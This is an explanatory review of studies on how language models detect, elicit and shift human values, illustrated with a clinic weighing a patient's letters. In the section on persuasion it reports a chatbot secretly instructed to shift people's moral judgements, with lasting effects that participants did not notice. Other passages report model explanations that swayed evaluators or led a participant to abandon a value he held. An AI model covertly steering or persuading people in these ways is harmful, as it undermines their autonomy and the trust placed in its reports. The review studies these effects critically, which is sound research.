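Suppose Mr Doyle writes, "Please keep the queue the way it has always been, so that we all follow the same rule and know where we stand." The words "always been" suggest tradition, "follow the same rule" suggests conformity, and "know where we stand" suggests security. Whoever labels the sentence has to decide which of these values is the main one.

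A wrong label changes what the clinic believes about him. Suppose a careful reader would label four statements in his letters as tradition, three as security and three as benevolence. If a model labels two of the tradition statements as security, the count becomes five for security, three for benevolence and two for tradition, which moves tradition from first to last. The clinic might then promise him a maximum waiting time when he wanted it to keep an old custom. A profile that used broader categories would hide this mistake, because tradition and security both belong to conservation.

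### Mentioning, supporting and ranking a value

A letter writer can mention a value without supporting it. Someone who writes "I don't care how you've always done it" is referring to tradition but opposes it. Supporting a value also doesn't show how the writer ranks it against others. A patient who praises both strict queue order and quick treatment for urgent cases hasn't told the clinic which should take priority when they conflict.

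*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), a study of Reddit posts, used one model to judge how strongly a sentence expresses a value and another to judge whether its stance toward that value is positive or negative. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes a scale that separates values a text merely mentions from those central to its reasoning. Even a central value may not be the writer's highest priority, because people write about whatever has gone wrong.

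Negative wording can also mislead. Someone who writes that a policy threatens public safety supports security and thinks it is at risk. For *ValuesML*, a collection of news articles and party manifestos, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts record whether a text presents each value as attained or constrained.

### A test on 1,000 Russian texts

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested 21 models on the simplest version of the task, naming the value a short text most clearly expresses. The test does not cover support or ranking.

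The researchers started with about 70,000 Russian texts, many of them messages on sensitive topics. A specialised model labelled them with Schwartz's ten values, and GPT-4.1 mini labelled many of them again. For each value, the researchers chose 100 texts on which the two models agreed. Twelve people with a guide to the values then labelled these texts, with two people labelling each one. The models' label remained the reference answer. At least one of the two people chose it for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%.

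The models under test saw only the names of the ten values, without definitions, and listed their top three. The two main measures were:

first-choice accuracy = texts where the first label matches the reference ÷ all texts

top-three accuracy = texts where any of the three labels matches the reference ÷ all texts

Excluding one model that often failed to give a usable answer, the models' first choice was correct 68.3% of the time on average, and their top three choices included the correct value 89.2% of the time. Random guesses would score 10% and 30%. Gemma 4 26B had the best first-choice accuracy, at 85.9%. The top-three score is relevant if a person will choose from the model's shortlist. If software counts only the first choice, the clinic should expect the lower score.

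Ambiguous texts explain little of the error. On the 611 texts where two people and two other models had all agreed on the reference label, the average model's first-choice accuracy rose only to 70.6%.

Gemma matched the reference more often than individual people did (78.1%). But models supplied the reference labels, and Gemma may label texts in similar ways, so this doesn't show that it recognises values better than people. Real letters would probably be harder, since the selection favoured clear examples. Better instructions may help. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, found that repeatedly revising a prompt in response to a model's errors brought the model's labels closer to those of experts.

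### Which values the models confused

In 50.9% of errors, the model chose a value next to the right one on Schwartz's circle. If each model's wrong labels had been shuffled at random among its errors, the figure would have been 24.4%. When a model chose a neighbouring value, it ranked the right one second or third 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for other errors.

In most of the common confusions, models mistook one value for another more often than the reverse. The table gives four of these confusions, with explanations from the researchers' review of texts that at least half the models got wrong in the same way.

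| Value in the text | Model's label | How often | Reverse error | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | Concern for everyone becomes care for particular people |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | Excitement becomes pleasure |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% | Following a rule becomes wanting the safety it brings |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | Inherited practice becomes obedience |

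Suppose 60 of the clinic's 300 letters call for equal access for all patients, including those in outlying villages. The average model recognised universalism only 47.5% of the time, so it would label about 28 of these letters correctly and about 18 as benevolence, which could lead the clinic to read those 18 as requests for kindness.

Reading more letters would not fix this, because the errors don't cancel out. Across the whole test, the models overstated the share of texts expressing openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated the share expressing conservation by 3.0. Even confusing two neighbouring values can put a text in the wrong broad group. For example, models often labelled security as power when they mistook protective action for domination.

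How often each error occurred also depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. Granite 3.3 8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism, while SOLAR 10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation. Models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than unrelated ones, so the clinic would need to test whichever model it used on letters that people had labelled.

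### Interviews and deliberations

Long conversations are harder to label than short texts because people reveal their values indirectly and in passing. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. Six experts identified the three most prominent values in each interview, and a majority vote determined the correct answer. The researchers also compared each expert with the other five to measure how well a person does the same task.

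| | Share of the top three values identified | Score for their order (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 58.2% | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56.6% | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1% | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 50.3% | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 24.9% | 17.9 |

Qwen3 was about as good as an expert at finding the values but clearly worse at ordering them, though 12 interviews are too few for precise comparisons. Rewording the prompt changed Qwen3's and Llama's answers less than the experts' answers differed from one another. Asking either model again in different words would therefore make its answer seem less debatable than it is.

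All four models identified security far more often than the experts did. But in the Russian test, models understated conservation, the group of values that includes security, so a clinic can't assume that a correction developed on one kind of text will work on another.

Van der Veek's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (2026), came closer to measuring which values people would put first. It used 20 conversations in which a chatbot helped someone reflect on their values in a decision about public safety. Two researchers recorded which of eight values, such as privacy, safety and fairness, each participant expressed. They also rated each value's importance and ranked the values, using statements in which the participant put one above another. After resolving their disagreements, they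 compared their results with those of three models small enough to run on a home computer: Qwen3.6 35B, Phi-4 Reasoning 14B and Gemma 4 E4B.

The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| | Between the two researchers | Between each model and the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Which values are present | 0.92 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
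| Importance of each value | 0.86 | 0.47 to 0.51 |
| Rank of each value | 0.82 | 0.54 to 0.57 |

The last two rows leave out values that both sides marked as absent, so the fair comparison is between figures in the same row. The models were nearly as good as the researchers at noticing values but much worse at judging their importance and rank. They seldom called a value unimportant when the researchers had called it important, or the reverse. More often, they recognised that a participant cared about both privacy and safety but misjudged how much, or which mattered more.

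Participants often named their values outright, which made the values easier to recognise. Neither researcher was an expert in human values, and agreement between two colleagues on 20 conversations may not hold more widely.

The models agreed with one another about rank (0.62 to 0.70) more than they agreed with the researchers, which suggests that they made some of the same mistakes. In the interview study, combining three models' answers improved scores by roughly 6 to 11 points over the average single model, but voting can't remove a bias that every model shares, such as reading too much security into people's words.

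### Inferring values from software documents

An organisation may want to know whose values a system might harm before anyone complains. Mougouei, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Toward explaining value concerns in software artifacts*, gave GPT-4 the documentation for 1,200 APIs, the interfaces through which phone apps use functions such as location tracking. GPT-4 suggested up to three ways each API might harm users' values. The clinic could do the same with the manual for its booking software. The output would be guesses about patients rather than a record of anything they said.

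Seven evaluators reviewed GPT-4's suggestions and could ask it for clarification or argue with it. They accepted 82% of the suggestions. To see how much GPT-4's explanations had swayed the evaluators, two raters examined 42 of the documents without those explanations and agreed on 21 genuine concerns. Judged against these concerns, 68% of GPT-4's suggestions were right, and it had found 52% of the concerns. The true share it found may be lower, because the raters started from a list of the values GPT-4 had flagged, though they could add others.

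In one case, GPT-4 read the documentation for a basic login error and invented a feature for managing user data, then reasoned that the feature could leak information and damage users' public image. In another, it judged that a networking library violated environmental protection because the library did not mention the environment. It also confused the security of software with the security of people's families or health.

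GPT-4 later rechecked the accepted concerns, and human raters judged those that remained. The raters upheld 78% of the concerns that evaluators had accepted immediately, but 68% of those accepted after clarification or debate. Mougouei and colleagues think GPT-4 had persuaded evaluators to accept weak claims. Weaker claims may also have been more likely to need discussion. Either way, staff would do well to form their own view of a document before reading the model's explanation.

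### How far people agree, and what ceiling that sets

People often disagree about which value a text expresses. The table compares annotator agreement across several studies, reported as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two annotators.

| Material | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about public safety | Two researchers | 0.92 |
| Texts written by GPT-4o | Two people | 0.81 |
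| Short Russian texts | Twelve trained people, two per text | 0.58 |
| News and manifestos in nine languages | 66 experts | 0.55 for ten values, 0.49 for nineteen |
| Two-hour interviews | Six experts | 0.39 |

The tasks differ, so small gaps in agreement mean little, but agreement was highest where speakers named their values or a model wrote the text. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) reports that story morals written by models expressed Schwartz's values more often than those written by people, whichever model labelled them. A detector that does well on model-written text may therefore do worse on patients' letters.

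Experts also disagree about which value a passage expresses. The figures for news and manifestos probably understate how much, because Scharfbillig and colleagues compared labels only where annotators had marked largely the same passage. This excludes cases where one expert saw a value and another saw none.

Some of the disagreement comes from the annotators' own values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of the 19 values. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw concern for all people in it, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly raters held a value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post. If only the clinic's managers label the letters, the results may partly reflect the managers'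 priorities.

Two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of just 0.20. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's was slightly lower, at 0.17, but rose to 0.29 after the researchers fine-tuned the model on posts that people had rated similarly. People therefore agreed with the fine-tuned model more than with each other.

Suppose 70% of readers think Mr Doyle's sentence expresses tradition and 30% think it expresses security. Two readers chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always answers "tradition" will agree with a random reader 70% of the time, and with the majority every time. The rate at which individual readers agree therefore doesn't limit how well a model can match the majority.

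The highest achievable score is lower when the aim is to match each reader, because no single label can match readers who disagree. Epstein and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.33 by adjusting predictions to each person's answers on 25 calibration questions. The clinic could use such predictions to estimate how a particular reader would interpret a letter, which may differ from what its writer meant. None of the studies in the table used the writer's or speaker's own account as the answer key. If most readers chose tradition but Mr Doyle mainly wanted to know when the doctor would see him, a model that agreed with the readers would be marked correct despite being wrong about him.

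## Learning one person's priorities through conversation

If the clinic can talk to Mr Doyle, it doesn't have to guess what he meant by his letter. A model could ask him directly what matters to him about booking, have him choose between two booking rules, or infer his priorities from a chat about his week.

| Method | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | He can raise something that nobody thought to ask about | He may call everything important, or not know what he would want in a case he hasn't met |
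| Chosen trade-offs | His choice shows what he would give up | Neither option may suit him, and his reason stays hidden |
| Ordinary talk | He doesn't have to sit through an interview | The model may take his silence on a subject for indifference |

### Questions written by a model

Much of the recent work on model-led interviews builds on *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). Until then, people who wanted a system to follow their preferences usually had to write instructions or label examples. Li and colleagues instead had GPT-4 interview people, choosing each question based on their earlier answers.

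They recruited 388 people and covered three subjects: which articles a person would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked some people open questions and others yes-or-no questions. For a third group, it made up specific cases to judge, such as stealing from a large corporation to feed one's family. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences without an interview.

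After five minutes, everyone judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from the transcript or the paragraph. Its score was the probability it had given the person's actual answer. If it predicted an 80% chance of "yes", it scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

GPT-4 generally made better predictions from the interviews than with no information about the person. The interviews also led to better predictions than the written paragraph in most comparisons, and people found them no more demanding than writing. The evidence for interviewing was weakest on the moral question, the subject closest to values, where the advantage over the paragraph was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

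An interview might still help, because people often don't think of an exception until they see it. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Similarly, Mr Doyle might write that everyone should wait their turn and still want the clinic to see a feverish child first.

### Better ways to choose the next question

In the 2023 study, GPT-4 had only a general instruction to ask something informative. Some later researchers trained models to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes one method, STaR-GATE, which teaches a model to seek more information when a task is ambiguous. *TO-GATE* (2025) penalises ineffective questions during training and adds a component to summarise the answers.

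*TO-GATE* reports better results than earlier methods on standard tests, but a language model also played the person answering the questions. Li and colleagues had tried something similar with GPT-4, which imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral question. A method that works on simulated users may therefore work less well with someone like Mr Doyle.

Other researchers calculate which question would be most useful. *GUIDE* (2026) picks the one with the highest expected information gain:

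expected information gain = uncertainty before the question − average uncertainty after the answer

Suppose that, by a model's estimate, Mr Doyle is equally likely to care most about custom or about certainty. Asking whether he wants a fair system would be useless, because he would say yes in either case. A better question is whether he would give up the old queue for a guaranteed date. Say the chance of a yes is 90% if he cares most about certainty and 20% if he cares most about custom. A yes would raise the probability that he cares most about certainty from 50% to 82%, and a no would lower it to 11%. The model starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss, and the answer would remove about 0.4 bits on average.

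*GUIDE* compares candidate questions as short templates and has the language model write out only the best one, which limits the computation needed. It can also choose a question because of the follow-up it makes possible. *Preference Construction* (2025) also plans ahead, searching through possible questions and answers to decide which two alternatives a person should compare next.

The calculation can only weigh the possibilities it includes. If the model considers only custom and certainty, it will never ask Mr Doyle about buses. *GUIDE* reduces this risk by adding new considerations to its list during the interview and by accepting remarks in the person's own words. It converts each remark into evidence and uses it to update the same estimate as for structured questions. It also asks for firm rules, such as "never book me on a Friday", which no set of weights can express.

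### A month of chats with Day

Yun and colleagues tested whether a model could learn people's values without interviewing them about values. Their 20 participants came from personal and professional networks, were 23 years old on average, and represented 15 cultural identities. For about a month, they exchanged messages with Day, a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed to behave like a good friend. They sent an average of 159 messages each, on subjects including rodeos, recipes and burnout.

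Day's basic instructions didn't mention values, but at the start of each session Gemini 2.5 Pro read the person's earlier messages and wrote Day a strategy. One version of Gemini's prompt included questions about the person's core motivations, fears and values. A chatbot without this help might have learned less.

The participants completed the PVQ-RR. Gemini then read each person's chats and predicted how that person would answer all 57 items. The predicted scores correlated with the participants' own at about 0.58. On average across the nineteen values, 30.1% of Gemini's ratings exactly matched the participants' and 63.6% were within one point.

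These figures are hard to judge without a comparison. A standard ranking of values would also correlate with many people's answers, as it does with most countries' averages. On a six-point scale, two ratings chosen at random fall within one point of each other 44% of the time. A model that always answered 5 would be within one point of everyone who answered 4, 5 or 6.

Weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones, is a stricter measure.

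| Value | Ratings within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Self-direction of action | 73.0% | 0.32 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Societal security | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction of thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

Gemini's ratings for self-direction of thought were usually close to participants' own, yet agreement was no better than chance. This can happen when almost everyone gives a similar rating, because a model can then be nearly right about each person without telling them apart. The questionnaire may also have contributed to the low agreement, since participants' answers to the three items for this value were barely consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.18).

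Gemini tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that its training data favours openness to change. Another possible cause is that tradition came up too rarely in the chats, since only 138 of the 2,207 topics that the software extracted from them concerned culture.

#### Two blind comparisons

Participants next saw two charts of their values, one from their own survey and one from Gemini's predictions, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the survey chart represented them better.

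Some of the five who preferred Gemini's chart may have been right. One realised she had misread some of the survey questions. Another thought she had picked too many answers in the middle of the scale, which she considered a Korean habit.

In the other comparison, participants read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions and used the PVQ-RR's six-point scale to rate how much each answer resembled them. An AI wrote all four answers, each using different information about the participant.

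| Basis for the answer | Duties of the wealthy | Community or individual freedom | Questions the participant chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with Day | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Survey scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite of the participant | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The AI did almost as well with nineteen survey scores as with a month of conversation. The small advantage of the chats may have had little to do with values, because they let the AI copy a person's phrasing and mention details such as a fear of heights, and participants gave one rating for both what an answer said and how it sounded. A questionnaire that takes about 20 minutes looks like a better use of time for the clinic than hours of chat, unless the clinic also wants to write in Mr Doyle's voice.

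### Why feeling understood is poor evidence

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Participants also gave an average rating of 3.95 out of 5 to the statement that a graph accurately represented their values. That graph showed the topics each person had discussed and how positively they had talked about them, so the rating does not measure the accuracy of Gemini's predictions, which were separate. People could recognise themselves in the graph because it contained their own remarks, without it having to put their values in the right order.

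A vague description can also feel accurate. The answers based on random values averaged about 3.5 out of 6, and some participants found them agreeable or general enough to fit almost anyone.

A model's explanation can also change the opinion that its rating is supposed to match. One man rated his country's security 5 out of 6 in the survey. Gemini gave it a 2, with the explanation that he never talked about it. After reading this, he decided that Gemini was right and that he just didn't think about the subject. We can't tell from his agreement whether he had learned something about himself or had been persuaded by a fluent explanation to give up a value he held.

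The figure of 13 also comes from a study with no comparison group, and people recruited through the researchers' networks may have wanted to be encouraging. Yun and colleagues say they studied how people perceived the AI's understanding, which may differ from how much it understood. Accuracy needs a separate test, in which the model records its prediction first and the person then answers without seeing it.

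### When most of the talk is about work

One participant pointed out that if she kept telling Day about her job, its impression of her would come only from her job. Focusing on one topic like this can greatly affect a profile even if the model labels every remark correctly.

Take Ms Rao, a nurse at the clinic who cares equally about achievement and caring for her family. When she talks about work, 60% of the values she expresses concern achievement and 10% concern caring. When she talks about home, the figures are reversed. If she divides her time equally between the two subjects, each value accounts for 35% of the total. If 80% of her talk is about work, the shares become:

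achievement = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

caring = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

Achievement now looks two and a half times as important to her as caring, although her priorities haven't changed. More conversations of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong profile.

Gemini made several errors that fit this pattern. It treated silence about national security as a lack of concern. It predicted that one man would rate caring for nature 2 out of 6, but he rated it 6 and was surprised that Gemini hadn't inferred a higher rating from his talk of meditation. It also relied too heavily on small details, citing another man's lunch of a cheap kebab as part of its evidence that he didn't care about wealth.

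A model could avoid some of these errors by tracking which parts of life a person has discussed and asking about the rest. It could also report when it has too little evidence to rate a value. Yun and colleagues recommend showing people how uncertain each inference is, which messages it is based on, and why it might be wrong, so that they can challenge it.

### Does the conversation change the answer?

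Asking Ms Rao about her family would fill a gap in her profile, but it might also make her family seem more important to her at that moment. In 2023, Li and colleagues looked for this kind of effect by comparing the judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph. They found no sign that the interviews had shifted people's judgements. However, they compared the share of each group that answered "yes", with only 20 to 30 people for each method on each subject, so they could easily have missed a moderate shift, or changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

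Rahman and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment to find such shifts and registered their plan in advance. They had 200 US adults give advice on dilemmas in three rounds. In the middle round, participants either talked to a model or read a fixed text.

Each dilemma set someone's own interests against other people's. In one, a 23-year-old who helps pay the rent and care for a younger sibling has signed a lease on a place two hours away. Every chat opened with the same message, asking what was worth weighing. The models' instructions named no values.

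The main outcome was personal focus:

personal focus = average score for openness to change and self-enhancement − average score for conservation and self-transcendence

A score of zero means a person gives both sides equal weight. Every group began slightly below zero, on the social side. After the chats, all three groups that had talked to a model scored above zero.

#### How large the shift was

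The effect size d gives the shift in standard deviations:

d = (change in the chat group − change in the reading group) ÷ standard deviation in the first round

For GPT-5.4, the chat group's score rose by 0.429 points more than the reading group's. Dividing that by the standard deviation of 0.837 points gives an effect size (d) of 0.51. The effect size was 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.37 for Gemini 3 Flash. The differences between the models were small enough to be due to chance.

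If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.51 would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 70% of it, and a shift of 0.37 would move them above about 64%. Shifts of this size are enough to change many people's position relative to others, though most would still have broadly similar priorities.

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Participants reported caring about others almost as much as before. Their uncentred ratings for self-transcendence fell by at most 0.20 points, but centring made the fall look larger because their average rating across all items rose. If Ms Rao's profile changed this way after a chat, it would be wrong to tell her colleagues that she had stopped caring about patients.

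#### What the reading group rules out

The people who read the fixed text saw the same dilemmas, wrote advice and answered the same questions as everyone else. The fixed text also appeared under the label "AI assistant", and the researchers had made it by combining output from the same three models. The extra shift in the chat groups therefore can't come merely from reading AI-written text, thinking about a dilemma or answering a questionnaire repeatedly.

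But besides being able to reply, people in the chat groups also spent about four minutes longer on the middle round. The live model could also introduce new considerations, while the fixed text restated ones already in the dilemma. The extra time or the new material might explain some of the shift.

Nobody in the experiment discussed the dilemma with another person. A ten-minute talk with a friend might have had the same effect, so the result may be about conversation in general rather than language models.

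Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models passed on an emphasis on personal success that earlier studies had found in their output. The shared direction of the shift fits this idea, but it could have other explanations. For example, everyone started on the social side, so a discussion that gave both sides equal time might have pulled them towards the personal one. Participants reused words and ideas from their chats in their advice, but this reuse didn't explain whose values shifted.

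People's ratings of the models' likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness did not reliably predict who had shifted either. Even if a patient sincerely says that a chatbot was helpful and neutral, the clinic can't infer that the chat didn't affect the patient's answers.

#### How long it lasted

By the next round, the difference from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points. That round used a new dilemma and no AI, so the shift may have faded with time or the new dilemma may have displaced it.

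The averages may hide a longer-lasting change. By the final round, differences among people who had talked to ChatGPT or Gemini had shrunk relative to those within the reading group, partly because the reading group's differences had grown. The people who had talked to a chatbot had become more alike in how strongly they favoured some values over others, though they hadn't adopted the same ranking of values.

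The results come from one session in which American adults advised strangers on three dilemmas, chosen because they involved the same kind of conflict. People deciding about their own lives might resist a model's influence more, or talk for longer and disclose more. The experiment didn't test whether the effect builds up over months of daily use.

Rahman and colleagues recommend that anyone using a chatbot to learn about people's values measure their priorities before the conversation, separately from it, or again later. The clinic could give Mr Doyle a short questionnaire before the interview and repeat it a week later.

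### When a chatbot tries to change someone's mind

The models in that experiment had instructions not to steer anyone. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied a chatbot instructed to steer people. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. In one of these acts, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly.

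Participants then discussed some of the scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if they had rated an act above 5 and for a stricter view if they had rated it below 5. For the other scenarios, a second chatbot talked about something unrelated to morality. Participants rated the scenarios again immediately afterwards and about two weeks later.

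| What the chatbot argued for | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| A more lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Nothing (unrelated chat) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the shift was still present two weeks later. Teng and colleagues also say the effect grew stronger over time, but the evidence for that is poor. Neither change between the second and third ratings was statistically significant. In the lenient condition, ratings fell by a further 0.17 points in those two weeks, but they fell by the same amount after unrelated chats.

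Some of the immediate change could have happened without persuasion. Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, a pattern called regression to the mean, and the chatbot always argued for moving toward the middle. The scenarios in the unrelated chats had an average rating near the middle, so rises and falls among them would largely have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. A comparison with equally extreme scenarios would have been more convincing.

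Dividing the immediate changes by the standard deviation of the first ratings gives a d of about 1.4 for stricter judgements and 0.7 for more lenient ones. Both are larger than the 0.37 to 0.51 that Rahman and colleagues found, but the comparison exaggerates the persuasive chatbot's effect. Each of its conditions included only ratings from one side of the scale, which makes the standard deviation smaller and d larger.

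The studies also measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked people to judge the same acts they had discussed, so remembering an argument or their earlier rating could affect their answers two weeks later. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values, with new questions and a new dilemma each time. A person could permanently change their mind about one manager's favouritism without changing how much they value fairness. Even in the Hong Kong study, the chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts.

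General values can shift for longer when someone tries to change them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, with no chatbot involved, whose effects on values were still detectable after four weeks. A chatbot meant to persuade might therefore have a longer effect than the brief shift in their own experiment.

People may not notice when a chatbot is trying to persuade them. Participants in Hong Kong found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the other chatbot. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the manipulation, although similar ratings are only indirect evidence. They also cite a study of biased writing assistants in which people's attitudes shifted even after they were warned about the bias.

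A conversation can change someone's priorities for good reasons. Mr Doyle might learn from the interview that strict queue order leaves some very sick patients waiting, and decide that he cares less about the old system than he thought. The clinic would then want his new answer. Asking him again a week later would show whether the change had lasted, but not whether it came from what he had learned or from the chatbot's persuasion. To find that out, someone at the clinic would have to read the transcript.

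## Whose values a model's own answers resemble

A busy receptionist might skip interviewing Mr Doyle and ask a model, "Which booking rule is fairer?" She hasn't told it whose priorities to favour, so its answer will favour some by default. To find out which, researchers give models surveys that people also fill in, without telling the models to answer as anyone in particular, and check whose answers the models' answers resemble.

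These defaults could affect summaries as well as direct advice. If the clinic asks a model to condense 300 letters into a page, the model has to treat some complaints as central and others as details. A model whose defaults favour personal choice might give most of the page to patients who want to pick their own appointments, and describe Mr Doyle's attachment to the old queue as resistance to change. A manager who shared those defaults would probably not notice. Survey results can't show that a model will slant a summary in this way, but the clinic can use them to decide whose letters to check first.

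### From survey questions to a comparison

A typical study has four steps:

1. Choose the questions. Some surveys cover only broad values, while others add opinions on subjects such as climate change or trust in institutions.
2. Ask each question many times, because a model may not give the same answer twice.
3. Convert the answers into scores, such as one for each of Schwartz's ten values.
4. Compare the scores with those of each group of people, including how widely people's answers spread.

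How researchers handle a model's answers can change the result, as can the format of the questions. Models refuse some questions, often the controversial ones, and researchers who drop those questions can't detect disagreement about them. Taking a model's most common answer hides the difference between a model that always answers "4" and one that answers "4" eleven times out of twenty and "2" the other nine. Keeping every answer raises another problem, because the spread of one model's repeated answers shows how changeable it is, while the spread of a population's answers shows how much people differ.

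### High correlation, poor agreement

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations by 940 people with ratings by two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Ratings can be exaggerated in this way and still correlate highly with people's. GPT-4o mini's ratings of the scenarios that Schröder and colleagues used show the same kind of exaggeration.

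Grizzard's team also found that one model used only 9 different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's average ratings took 57 different values. Some of this difference is expected, because an average can fall anywhere between two points on a scale, while a single rating is often a round number. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people judged very differently, which rounding alone would not explain.

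Models can exaggerate human preferences in forced choices too. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always saving humans over animals, people scored 0.6 and versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024 scored above 0.9. Similarly, a model could agree with the clinic's patients that urgent cases should come first, but prioritize them so heavily that nobody else got an appointment.

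### Which Europeans the models match

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) examined which people's answers are closest to the default answers of language models. The Ghent University team asked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large, 47 questions from the European Social Survey. They asked each question 20 times and compared the most common answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The analysis left out eight questions that at least one model would not answer.

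For each person and question, the score was:

match = 1 − (distance between the person's answer and the model's ÷ number of possible answers)

If a patient answers 2 on a six-point scale and the model answers 5, the match is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The models' average match across all questions and people ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest.

That ranking may be misleading, because a model can score well by choosing the middle of the scale. Suppose half of a clinic's patients answer 2 on a five-point scale and half answer 4. A model that answers 3 matches no patient but scores 0.8, the same as a model that matches half of them exactly. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large both tended to pick the middle of the scale.

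Most models showed a similar pattern across groups. The table shows the largest gap between countries and three of the gaps between social groups, averaged over the ten models.

| Comparison | Better matched | Worse matched | Gap in match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Religion | Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| How people feel about their household income | Most comfortable | Least comfortable | 0.039 |
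| Gender | Women | Men | 0.010 |

A gap of 0.09 is about half a point per question on a six-point scale. Eastern Orthodox Christians were also among the worst matched, while people with more education or white-collar jobs were among the better matched. But among types of settlement, the models best matched people living on farms or in the open countryside, so the clinic shouldn't assume that the models will misjudge patients from outlying areas.

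Some of the religious gap may come from the choice of questions. Several were about gay and lesbian rights, which most of the models either supported or declined to discuss. Wightman and colleagues suggest that respondents with traditional or conservative views may account for much of the difference.

Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individual match scores. For every model, country explained at least about as much as 15 social characteristics combined. To check whether countries differed only because some have more graduates or fewer religious people, the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country a similar social mix. The gaps between countries barely changed.

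Country mattered much less for most models when the researchers used only the 21 questions from a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire. A country's politics and media may shape opinions on public issues more than they shape basic values.

Country and social characteristics together explained only 28% to 43% of the variation, depending on the model. Two Swedes of the same age, religion and income could therefore differ widely in how closely they match a model. Belonging to a well-matched group is weak evidence that a model's defaults suit a particular patient.

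### What the models favour

When models' answers differ from people's, the models often give less weight to protecting the group. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of moral violations with those from an earlier human sample. The models ranked the types of violation in roughly the same order as people, but on average they judged harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly, and disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violations of sanctity more leniently.

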